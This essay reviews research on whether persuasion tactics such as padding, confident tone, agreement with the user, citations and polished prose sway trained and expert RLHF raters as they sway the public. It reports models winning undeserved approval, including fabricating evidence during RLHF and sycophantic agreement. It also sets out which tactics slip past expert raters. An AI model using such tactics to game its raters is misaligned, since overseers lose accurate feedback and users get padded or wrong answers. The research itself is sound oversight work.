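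People with no personal stake in a judgment may still think carefully because it affects others, as Chaiken suggests of jurors. A rater who thinks about the eventual user might do the same. Pay and quality checks could also make a rater want more confidence before submitting a score. But people sometimes aim to make a good impression instead of an accurate judgment, and a rater with that aim may favor answers in the style the developer is known to like.

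The theories show where a skeptic should expect carry-over, but neither predicts how large any of these effects will be for raters, and the third premise depends on their size. The students in Chaiken's experiment gave opinions on proposals that had no correct answer to look up, whereas a rater can sometimes settle the matter by checking a fact.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

Chaiken chose proposals that most students opposed, so persuading them usually meant changing a view they already held, whereas a rater may have no view about which of two answers is better. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that raters often form judgments on the spot, searched a public dataset called PRISM for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the rater had no real preference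 in 25 of these, and in 14 had formed one at the time from whatever seemed important. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words.

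A model could not learn to exploit the change in ratings for the reply to "Hello", because the reply was identical each time. The reactor requests differed in wording, so a model could learn to use wording that lowers harm ratings. Across pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. But a model would benefit only if most raters gave the same wording the lower harm rating.

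PluriHarms also reports that removing less consistent raters changed 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts. The researchers judged consistency by how often a person gave conflicting scores to similar requests. The less consistent half had rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so removing such people made the verdicts stricter. Some of this difference may come from the scoring scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

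This result concerns the harmfulness of requests rather than the quality of answers. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so their evidence applies mainly to close calls and questions of value. A factual comparison can also be a close call for a rater who doesn't know the subject, as with the two answers about lead.

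### Which tactics can reach a rater

Many persuasion tactics depend on something that a rater comparing two anonymous answers lacks. The table sorts tactics by what they need to work. The predictions follow from the conditions of rating, and measurements of individual tactics could prove them wrong.

| What the tactic needs | Examples | Likely effect on the rater |
|---|---|---|
| A source the audience knows | A famous speaker; a trusted political party | Little, unless the answer claims or cites an authority |
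| A relationship | Returning a favor; trust between friends | Very little, unless the rater also held the conversation |
| A personal stake | Fear of illness; a limited offer | Weak, mainly through sympathy with the user |
| Only the text | Many claims; length; a confident tone; neat layout | Potentially the same as on the public |

An anonymous answer can still show signs of authority, such as technical terms or a citation of a well-known hospital, and a rater may apply the rule that experts know best. WebGPT's raters had instructions to reward reliable references, so a respectable citation counted in an answer's favor even before they checked whether it supported the claim.

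Relationships matter a good deal in ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their persuaders and participants were strangers. A contractor who reads a single reply to someone else's question has no relationship with the model. Anthropic's early crowdworkers had a brief one, because they held the conversations they rated.

A warning that a product will sell out tonight should have no effect on a rater who is not buying it. A frightening answer about a child's symptoms might still score well if the rater imagines a worried parent and thinks the urgency is appropriate. Raters also have some personal stakes, such as their politics. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe how people who want to defend their existing views choose whichever rule supports those views, trusting an expert who agrees and finding a reason to distrust one who does not. An answer that agrees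 with a rater's politics could get a higher rating for this reason, but the model would have to guess the rater's politics.

Few of the tactics that sales manuals teach need only the text, but one of them, supplying facts and evidence, worked best in the political experiments. A model could use it on a rater it knew nothing about. This counts against the first premise, because knowledge gained from the public can apply to raters if it concerns features of the text that affect most readers. This tactic might backfire with a careful rater, though, because an answer with 37 claims gives the rater more chances to find a false one.

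Text alone can also convey a confident tone, but this did not explain the models' success with the public. In the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' lead. Confidence may therefore matter more to how people score an answer than to whether they change their minds about a policy.

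## Which persuasion tactics still work on trained and expert raters?

Under the third premise of the skeptical argument, tactics in the text itself, such as length, tone, citations and layout, should lose most of their effect on trained or expert raters. Researchers have tested several of these tactics on scientists, trained writers and paid annotators. However, they seldom showed the same text to lay people, and only a few experiments changed one feature at a time.

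### Length

The clearest experiment comes from scientific peer review. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sends each submitted paper to several researchers for written reviews, and a meta-reviewer oversees them. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked participants in the 2022 conference to score the quality of the reviews on a 7-point scale.

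Their randomized trial used ten reviews, each of a different paper. The researchers wrote a longer version of each review by adding text with no new information. They repeated the summary in other sections of the form, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 evaluators then received one paper and either the original or the longer version of its review, chosen at random. The evaluators had relevant expertise, but none had handled that paper for the conference. They did not know that the experiment was about length.

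Padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56 points. Padding added 0.58 points among the 334 evaluators who had served as reviewers and 0.39 among the 124 who had served as meta-reviewers. Experience may make evaluators somewhat less susceptible to padding, but the second group is small and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Among reviewers, a padded review had a 65% chance of outscoring an original, counting ties as half. Among meta-reviewers, the chance was 61%. Both figures would be 50% if length made no difference.

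Goldberg and colleagues also estimated how much reviews differ in actual quality, after allowing for harsh or lenient evaluators and for random variation. Their estimate implies a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Padding therefore raised scores by nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation, giving an average review roughly the score expected for one better than 75% of the others.

Scores also rose on each of the four specific criteria. The largest increase, 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, was for whether the review covered everything it should. An evaluator who reads quickly may see a full text box and assume that the reviewer covered the topic. Scores for how well the review supported its claims rose by 0.31 points, although the padding added no support for them.

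Feedback raters work differently in some ways. A rater who sees two answers side by side may notice that the longer one says the same things in three times as many words, whereas each evaluator in the trial saw only one version. The evaluators were also volunteers, and nothing depended on their scores. The trial shows that padding works on experts, but because it had no lay group, it doesn't show whether padding works less well on them than on the public.

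Votes on public websites allow a rough comparison. Researchers often analyze them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength and predicts who wins from the difference. They can add a term for length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (normalized difference in length)

Here p is the chance that system A's answer wins, and γ measures how much voters favor longer answers. If the two systems are equally strong and γ is 0.25, one extra unit of length in A's answer raises p from 50% to about 56%.

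On Arena, the public voting site, γ for length was 0.25. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a γ of 0.33 among public voters comparing models that search the web. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Their γ was 0.14, about half that of public voters.

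The difference may come from the questions rather than the raters, though. When public voters asked Miroyan's models to look up a simple fact, their preference for length (γ) fell to 0.16, almost as low as the researchers'.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed about 12,000 of the researchers' votes. They found no clear effect of length after adjusting for citations and for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. In a second dataset, however, PhD-level annotators strongly preferred longer answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference went with a 21-point higher chance of winning. That dataset has only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models, so the apparent effect of length may reflect other differences between those models.

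Length also predicts how people rate peer reviews outside the trial. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a set of 50 reviews, human annotators' ratings of how well a review supported its claims correlated at 0.77 with its word count and at 0.45 with the share of its claims that came with any evidence. In a larger set of 509 reviews, ratings of objectivity correlated at 0.33 with word count and at 0.10 with the share of supported claims. These figures don't establish a bias, because longer reviews may be better, but Goldberg's trial shows that extra words alone can produce part of such a correlation.

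### A confident tone

Hosking and colleagues ran their test of confident tone with crowdworkers in 2023. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty, and other instructions to use simpler or more complex language. The models summarized news articles, described products and explained how to do everyday tasks. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

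An instruction to sound confident might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so Hosking and colleagues labeled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that hesitant answers were often shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

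Ratings of quality correlated 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. The direction of these relationships is unclear, because people may also call an answer assertive when they already think it is good. In another part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did, so even a rater who notices that an answer is wrong about lead may take off only a few points.

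The researchers recruited these crowdworkers on Prolific and required native English and a perfect approval record on earlier tasks, but the workers were not trained contractors. In more than 97% of checks, they gave a lower score to an answer that belonged to a different question, so they were attentive. But they had no particular knowledge of the subjects. The error labels are also imperfect, because the researchers who made them had designed the experiment and expected a particular result.

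*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which human judges did not penalize expressions of uncertainty, though language models acting as judges did. This is compatible with Hosking's result, because Hosking's models had instructions to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. A rater may accept "the lead probably stays in the water" but still mark down an answer whose writer seems not to know the subject.

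A confident tone is one of the most obvious ways to win undeserved approval, but none of these experiments shows how much it influences a subject expert or a contractor working from a manual. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, the top model in their ranking, and listed its precise technical vocabulary among its strengths. Scientists may like this vocabulary because it makes an answer sound expert, but it also makes an answer clearer, and the votes don't show how much each reason mattered.

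### Agreement and flattery

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect in the choices of Anthropic's early crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and used these features to predict which answer the worker had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, which is about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest. Workers also tended to prefer truthful answers.

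Sharma and colleagues then ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued convincingly for it. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. A reward model trained partly on human judgments chose the false answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

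The false answers in this experiment were unusually persuasive. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This selection resembles the pressure of feedback training more closely than ordinary sampling does. Flattery probably explains little of the result, because the workers had not stated the mistaken beliefs themselves. They were more likely responding to convincing writing on subjects they did not know well and could not check.

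Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. To allow for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, classified users' claims by whether they were valid before assessing how agreeable each answer was. They examined three sets of human choices: one from public voters on Arena, one from Anthropic's early crowdworkers, and Community Alignment, from annotators recruited in five countries for a project on differences in values. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

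| People choosing | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena's public voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment annotators | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When one answer in a pair was more agreeable than the other, the crowdworkers and the public both preferred it about 59% of the time. The crowdworkers seem slightly more drawn to agreement overall only because their pairs differed in agreeableness more often. In this comparison, the second premise is true, since paid crowdworkers differ from website visitors, but the third is false. The Community Alignment annotators preferred the more agreeable answer about 52% of the time, close to chance.

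The groups differed more when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points for public voters, 3.4 for crowdworkers and −2.3 for the Community Alignment annotators, who slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among public voters but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowdworkers. So the paid groups resisted some kinds of unwarranted agreement better than the public did.

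This comparison cannot separate the effect of who the raters were from the effect of the task they were given. Arena's voters chose their own questions, whereas Anthropic's workers played the part of a user, and the Community Alignment annotators may have thought more about values because the project was about values. None of the three groups consisted of subject experts. Another limitation is that a language model judged how agreeable the answers were, although its labels matched the majority view of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

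Evidence on experts again comes from NeurIPS, where Goldberg and colleagues compared how authors scored reviews that recommended accepting their paper with how the same authors scored reviews that recommended rejecting it. They matched 418 pairs of reviews that were similar in length and that other evaluators had scored within a point of each other. Authors scored the favorable review 1.41 points higher on average, more than twice the effect of padding. They also thought it was better supported and more constructive.

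The other evaluators, who had no paper at stake, did not strongly tend to prefer favorable reviews. Authors may be partly right, because they know their own work and can see when a critic has misunderstood it. Still, the size of the difference suggests that expertise does not stop people from being swayed by praise of their own work. An expert who puts their own opinion in a prompt and then judges the replies may be in a similar position.

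### Citations and signs of authority

A citation can look authoritative without supporting the claim beside it, as when the wrong answer about lead cites a hospital's page about killing bacteria. To test whether such citations win votes, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it, in about 800 conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis of their researchers' votes. The table gives the Bradley–Terry coefficients from both studies. A positive coefficient means voters favored answers with more of that feature.

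| Feature | Public voters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that do not | 0.273 | −0.154 |

Among the public, an irrelevant citation was associated with almost as much benefit as a supporting one, but researchers penalized an answer for a citation that was irrelevant or contradicted the claim about as much as they rewarded it for a supporting one. This is some of the strongest evidence for the third premise, because citing sources that don't support the claim appears to backfire when experts judge the answer.

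The public voters tended to favor answers that cited technical forums, community blogs and social media, and to disfavor those that cited Wikipedia, so they were not simply deferring to prestigious sources either. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

Both analyses are correlational, and the sites work differently. On the researchers' site, both models receive the same 30 passages from published papers, so a model has less opportunity to impress raters by citing additional sources. The researchers also asked about scientific literature and had training for the task.

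Hou's reanalysis shows more clearly what the researchers disliked. Answers with more citations did slightly worse when their sources were equally varied, by 3.5 points per standard deviation, while answers with more varied sources did slightly better when the number of citations was equal, by 1.8 points. Citing the same paper ten times would therefore not help an answer. This explains how Zhao and colleagues could find a small positive effect of citation count in the same votes, since they did not separate the number of citations from their variety.

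The PhD-level annotators in Hou's second dataset had similar preferences. They also penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points for each standard deviation. Raters can easily spot this mismatch without opening any sources. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts sometimes judge citations by shortcuts, and recommend giving them clear criteria and tools for reading the cited text.

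*OmniScientist* (2025), however, reports that human evaluators of literature reviews consistently preferred the ones with more citations, even when the text said little about each source. It describes citation count as almost decisive when the counts differed greatly between two reviews, and attributes the preference to the scholarly look of a page full of references. But a literature review is supposed to cover its field, so an evaluator may have a good reason to prefer one that cites more papers.

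Wen and colleagues report that models learned to fabricate supporting evidence during RLHF. Made-up evidence may be harder to catch than an irrelevant citation, because it can appear to fit the claim exactly until someone looks for the source.

Zhao and colleagues removed formatting from the answers that researchers voted on, because earlier studies had found that bold text, bullet points and emojis can influence voters on general sites. They told the models to write plain text and had another model clean up the results. This made the votes a better measure of content, but it leaves open whether formatting would have swayed the researchers too.

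### Polished prose

Experts and lay readers disagree most sharply about AI-written literature. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 people with training in creative writing at the Master of Fine Arts (MFA) level and 516 college-educated general readers. They read one human and one AI passage, unlabeled, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

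At first the AI models worked only from instructions and examples. The study's odds ratios imply that, at this stage, trained readers chose the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time, compared with about 57% for general readers. For style, the figures were about 29% and 51%. Trained readers therefore usually rejected AI passages that general readers chose slightly more often than not.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors. Trained readers now chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time and for style 74% of the time, compared with 70% and 80% for general readers. The gap between the two groups on quality fell from about 30 points to 12, because trained readers' preferences changed much more than general readers' did.

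This was partly because fine-tuning removed habits that experts disliked. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were much less likely to choose passages that detection software identified as AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers did not penalize recognizable AI writing. Fine-tuning cut the share of passages the software flagged from 97% to 3%.

Literary quality has no answer key, and the later passages may have been better, so this result doesn't show that the model deceived the experts. The fine-tuning also covered only 30 of the 50 authors, so the two rounds are not exactly comparable. The result matters for the third premise because the experts were resisting particular features of the writing, and most of their resistance disappeared when those features were gone. A skeptic who relies on experts' dislike of a tactic in today's models should expect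 that dislike to matter less once training has changed the models' style.

Trained readers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.41 in the first round and 0.67 in the second, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. Strong agreement can help a developer who wants to teach a model good prose, but it may also reflect a shared weakness for some superficial feature.

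### How the tactics compare

The experts resisted tactics whose faults their expertise helped them recognize. Scientists marked down irrelevant citations, and trained writers disliked clichéd prose. But the NeurIPS evaluators still rewarded padding, even though anyone who reads closely enough can recognize repeated text. Expertise may therefore help more with errors of substance than with tactics that exploit quick reading. Only a few studies show this pattern, and most of them did not test text chosen for its ability to mislead experts.

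None of these studies tested emotional appeals, reciprocity or social proof on trained or expert raters, so the effect of these tactics on such raters is unknown. Reciprocity means doing someone a favor so that they feel obliged to return it, and social proof means claiming that many other people agree.

| Tactic | Lay people | Trained or expert judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding and length | Longer answers win more votes | Padding added 0.56 points out of 7; results from votes are mixed | Carries over, perhaps more weakly |
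| Confident tone | Crowdworkers missed more factual errors | No direct test | Untested |
| Agreement with the user | Modest preference, larger on some mistaken claims | Similar overall in crowdworkers; almost none in Community Alignment annotators | Carries over to some paid raters; weakens in others |
| Praise of the judge's own work | No direct test | Large effect on authors; no strong trend in other experts | Works on experts with a stake |
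| More citations | Clear preference | Very small or negative effect in researchers' votes | Weakens |
| Irrelevant citations | Almost as helpful as relevant ones | Researchers marked them down | Backfires |
| Generic AI prose | Preferred for quality | Strongly disliked until fine-tuning changed the style | Backfires at first |
| Rich formatting | Can influence votes | Removed before researchers voted | Untested |
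| Emotional appeals, reciprocity, social proof | Not covered by these studies | Not covered by these studies | Untested |

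## How much do training, expertise, rubrics and time change a rater's susceptibility?

The scientists who marked down irrelevant citations had both expertise and training, but raters at a data company may have only one of these. A chemist might know the subject but have to work quickly, while a careful generalist might have the training but not know any chemistry. The third premise is that raters differ from the public in ways that make most tactics less effective on them. Whether that is true of a particular rater therefore depends on which of these differences the rater has.

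A change in working conditions can also change which errors raters make without reducing the total. Suppose raters pick the wrong answer in 20 of 100 comparisons because it is longer, and their employer then warns them about padding. Now they make that mistake only 5 times, but in 15 other comparisons they reject the right answer because it is long. They are still wrong 20 times, though a test for favoring length would show a large improvement. With these raters, a model would now win less approval than before by padding its answers, and more by cutting useful detail.

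### Training

Much of the research on training raters concerns managers who score employees' work. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a meta-analysis, distinguishes four kinds of training. Rater error training warns raters about common mistakes. Performance dimension training teaches them the criteria in advance, and behavioral observation training teaches them to notice and record what happened. Frame-of-reference training gives them a shared standard by showing them what kind of performance deserves which score.

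The rating errors researchers have studied most include leniency (scoring everyone too high) and halo (letting one overall impression affect the score on every criterion). Reducing these errors does not necessarily make ratings more accurate. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training significantly reduced halo, more for one job than for another, but did not improve accuracy.

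In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy, and people who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training. A likely reason is that people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others, so a rater who tries hard to avoid halo may report differences that do not exist.

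A guideline telling feedback raters not to favor long or confident answers resembles error training. It names a bias but does not help the rater tell whether a long answer is padded or thorough.

Frame-of-reference training is meant to supply that help. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, a trainer reads out the definition of each criterion and describes behavior at different levels of the scale. Trainees score a practice video and compare their scores as a group. The trainer then gives the target score for each criterion and explains why. Feedback raters would practice on a language model's answers instead of videos. The confident answer about lead in tap water could appear with a low target score and a note that boiling leaves the lead behind.

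*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training is an effective way to improve accuracy. One of the accuracy measures that improved most was whether a rater's scores on a criterion rise and fall with the target scores from one person being rated to the next. A rater can do well on this measure while being too generous to everybody. Such generosity would not matter much in RLHF, where the reward model is often trained only on which of two answers the rater judged better.

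In this research, though, accuracy means closeness to target scores, which usually come from experienced assessors who rate the same performance and agree on a score. This training therefore moves raters' scores toward those of whoever set the targets. If the people who set the targets also overrate fluent, well-organized answers, trainees will learn to overrate them too, and their measured accuracy will rise. Critics have long complained that these experts often disagree and that researchers define the "true" score in different ways.

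Experts may also gain less from such training than beginners, and many of the experiments used students with little rating experience. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none and had them assess trainees suturing and tying knots. The training had no significant effect. The surgeons may already have shared a standard, but a trial of 47 people could also miss a modest improvement.

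The positive results also call for some caution. *Rater training*, a study of which parts of the training matter, criticizes earlier experiments for weak control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. Repeated practice at rating did improve accuracy compared with a stricter control group. Data companies could add such practice cheaply, and the calibration weeks at the start of a typical contract already serve a similar purpose.

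### Trained raters and long essays

Of the tasks with a long research history, scoring student essays is the most similar to feedback rating. Testing companies train people to apply a rubric to large numbers of texts, and researchers have checked for decades whether surface features influence the scores. Longer essays get higher scores. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the correlation between length and score was between 0.50 and 0.70 in most of the studies in one review.

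A long essay may simply be the work of a better writer. To allow for this, Fleckenstein and colleagues analyzed 2,389 English essays alongside the students' English grades, reading and listening results, and opinions of their own writing. The students, who attended secondary schools in Germany and Switzerland, had 30 minutes to argue about what makes a good teacher. Highly experienced raters at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL English test, scored each essay from 0 to 5.

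These measures of ability, together with background details such as country and gender, explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. Among students with the same measured ability, those who wrote 82 more words (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 points higher. The rubric's criteria are good organization, well-developed ideas and accurate English, and they don't include a word count. But developing an idea takes space, and reading and listening tests don't measure everything that makes a good writer, so some of the 0.3 points was probably deserved.

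The researchers then gave the same rubric to 84 trainee teachers who had never rated texts like these. Each scored nine essays from a set of 45, chosen so that length was unrelated to the professional score. The trainees gave short essays 3.11 on average and long ones 2.70, the reverse of the usual preference for length. The penalty for length was largest for weak essays, as the table shows.

| Professional score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
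|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

This result could mean that the trainee teachers were biased against length, perhaps because they thought of writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a longer text contains more of them. Or the professionals may have been biased in favor of length. In that case, a long essay with a professional score of 2 was worse than a short one with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark it down.

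Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that beginners are less biased than highly trained raters, and suggest that the professionals are at least partly right to value length. That is a reasonable guess for teenagers writing in a foreign language under a time limit, because producing 400 words in half an hour takes some fluency. It doesn't apply to language models, which can easily produce 4,000 fluent words on any subject.

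The professionals' training had taught them to treat length as a prominent sign of quality in this kind of essay, so their preference for longer essays came at least partly from that training. Experience does not seem to remove the preference. In two earlier studies, the link between length and score was slightly stronger among experienced raters than among novices. One suggested remedy is to train raters on examples that vary in length at every score level, including short essays with high scores and long essays with low ones.

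These results are awkward for the skeptical argument. Trained raters did differ from untrained ones, as its second premise says, but the trained raters were the ones who rewarded length. A model that had learned from pretraining that longer answers impress people would have done better with the trained raters than with the untrained ones.

### Expertise

The best evidence that experts can escape a common bias comes from a trial of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from an initial figure. Psychologists have found anchoring in forecasts, purchases, negotiations and legal judgments. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also affects researchers who revise their first score for a paper.

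In one experiment, 108 people who had or were pursuing a PhD and had recently published in computer science each reviewed the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The control group saw an animated graph in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a 5-point scale. The other group initially saw only the first frame of the animation, where the rating reached 2.23. After this group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise.

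The stuck graph lowered scores at first, and after the correction they rose to about the control group's level.

| Score | First score, stuck graph | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for conclusions, out of 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring on either the evidence score or the overall score. The evidence result is more convincing because it rules out a failure to adjust. The uncertainty range for the revised overall score includes the gap that existed before anyone revised, so substantial anchoring remains possible on that measure.

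This supports the skeptic, since a bias that is common elsewhere did not appear among experts doing expert work. But the study had no lay group for comparison, so expertise may not be the reason. The researchers designed the paper to be easy to interpret without specialist knowledge. Participants also worked one-to-one with an experimenter on a video call and justified each score in a sentence, which probably made them more careful than a contractor working alone.

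The 26 participants who were not confident in their reviews may have behaved differently. Their revised scores averaged 5.62 and their control scores 6.15, whereas both averages were 6.00 among confident reviewers. Because the sample is so small, Liu and colleagues present this only as something for later research to examine. The difference would fit the idea that expertise helps less just outside a specialty, as when a chemist rates an answer about old plumbing.

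Participants in the trial also got a clear new graph at the right moment, and the experimenter told them to look at it. Feedback raters rarely get such help. A rater who prefers the wrong answer about lead might change the rating just as fully after reading the water company's advice, but someone has to find that advice first.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists specific criteria that raters must check before they award points, which should help against tactics that work through a general impression. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with simple preferences among experienced lawyers.

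Fifty-one practicing lawyers took part, 11 from two large American law firms and 40 through the data company Snorkel AI. They had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. The 30 tasks, such as redrafting a clause in a client's favor or preparing questions for a jury, came from a private collection owned by Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their field.

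The researchers needed a standard of quality independent of both methods, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three versions of each document. It was told to make the depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance of each version "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". On some tasks, a lawyer scored all three versions with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. On others, the lawyer compared the versions two at a time and picked the better one.

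Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubrics did. For each task, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order and 0.5 if two neighboring levels swap. It averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. In individual comparisons, lawyers preferred the better document 66.9% of the time, whereas individual rubric scores favored it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for a rubric.

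Individual lawyers misjudged about one pair in three, yet the pooled order was nearly perfect. Each task had about 17 votes on each pair of levels, enough for a moderate tendency to outweigh random error. A reward model pools judgments in a similar way, and it will learn a tendency to favor length as reliably as one to favor quality.

The two tendencies are hard to tell apart in this dataset because the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A rater who always chose the longer document would have picked the better one more often than any lawyer in the study did.

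Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent document and had Claude rewrite the weaker one so that the difference in length was roughly reversed. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. In the original pairs, the lawyers had chosen the excellent documents 70.3% of the time, but in the new pairs they chose them only 43.7% of the time.

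To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

share choosing excellent, before = 50% + Q + L

share choosing excellent, after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between 70.3 and 43.7, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, but this estimate is rough, with an uncertainty range of about 44% to 94%.

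This isn't necessarily bias. Legal work often improves when it covers more exceptions and details, and the rewritten documents may have contained useful analysis that the short ones lacked. Yang and colleagues say their method can't separate bias from a real improvement in quality. Even so, when the longer of two documents came from a writer instructed to be only good or intermediate, lawyers with years of practice usually preferred it.

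The lawyers' rubric scores favored the better documents only 54.2% of the time, so they barely reflected the differences in quality that the researchers had created. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, documents from different levels received the same points. Because the better documents were nearly always longer, the scores also seem to have favored length very little. Training on such scores would do little to encourage a model to pad its answers or to improve them, at least in the ways this study measured.

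Other rubrics might do better, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not have matched the qualities they varied. A rubric can also leave out qualities its writers did not anticipate, such as the strategic sense that an experienced lawyer recognizes but finds hard to put into a list.

Essay research suggests that narrow criteria resist surface features better than broad ones. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of primary school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with raters' scores for content but at only 0.09 with their scores for grammar and spelling. More text does not change whether a given word is misspelled. In another study they cite, trainee teachers were explicitly told to grade only content, a broader criterion, but errors in punctuation, grammar and spelling still affected their grades. A confident tone may influence scores on a criterion such as "explains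 the risk clearly", but it would have almost no effect on "states that boiling does not remove lead".

### Time

Theories of careful and careless thinking predict that raters with little time will rely more on cues such as length, and the lawyers worked quickly. At the median pace, a lawyer spent about six minutes on the three comparisons in a task, enough to read 500 words of each document at 250 words a minute. But in half of the comparisons, one document was longer than the other by roughly 600 words or more. Many of the lawyers must have skimmed, even though the instructions allowed up to 20 minutes for each judgment.

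Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may be quick partly because people use shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. If so, a developer who chooses comparisons to save time also gets the raters' preference for length.

More time alone might not fix this. The advantage of comparisons over rubrics was similar for quick and slow judgments. But the lawyers chose their own pace, and someone may take longer because a pair is difficult or because they were interrupted. Giving some raters two minutes and others twenty to judge the same pairs of answers would be a much better test of how far a time limit strengthens a tactic.

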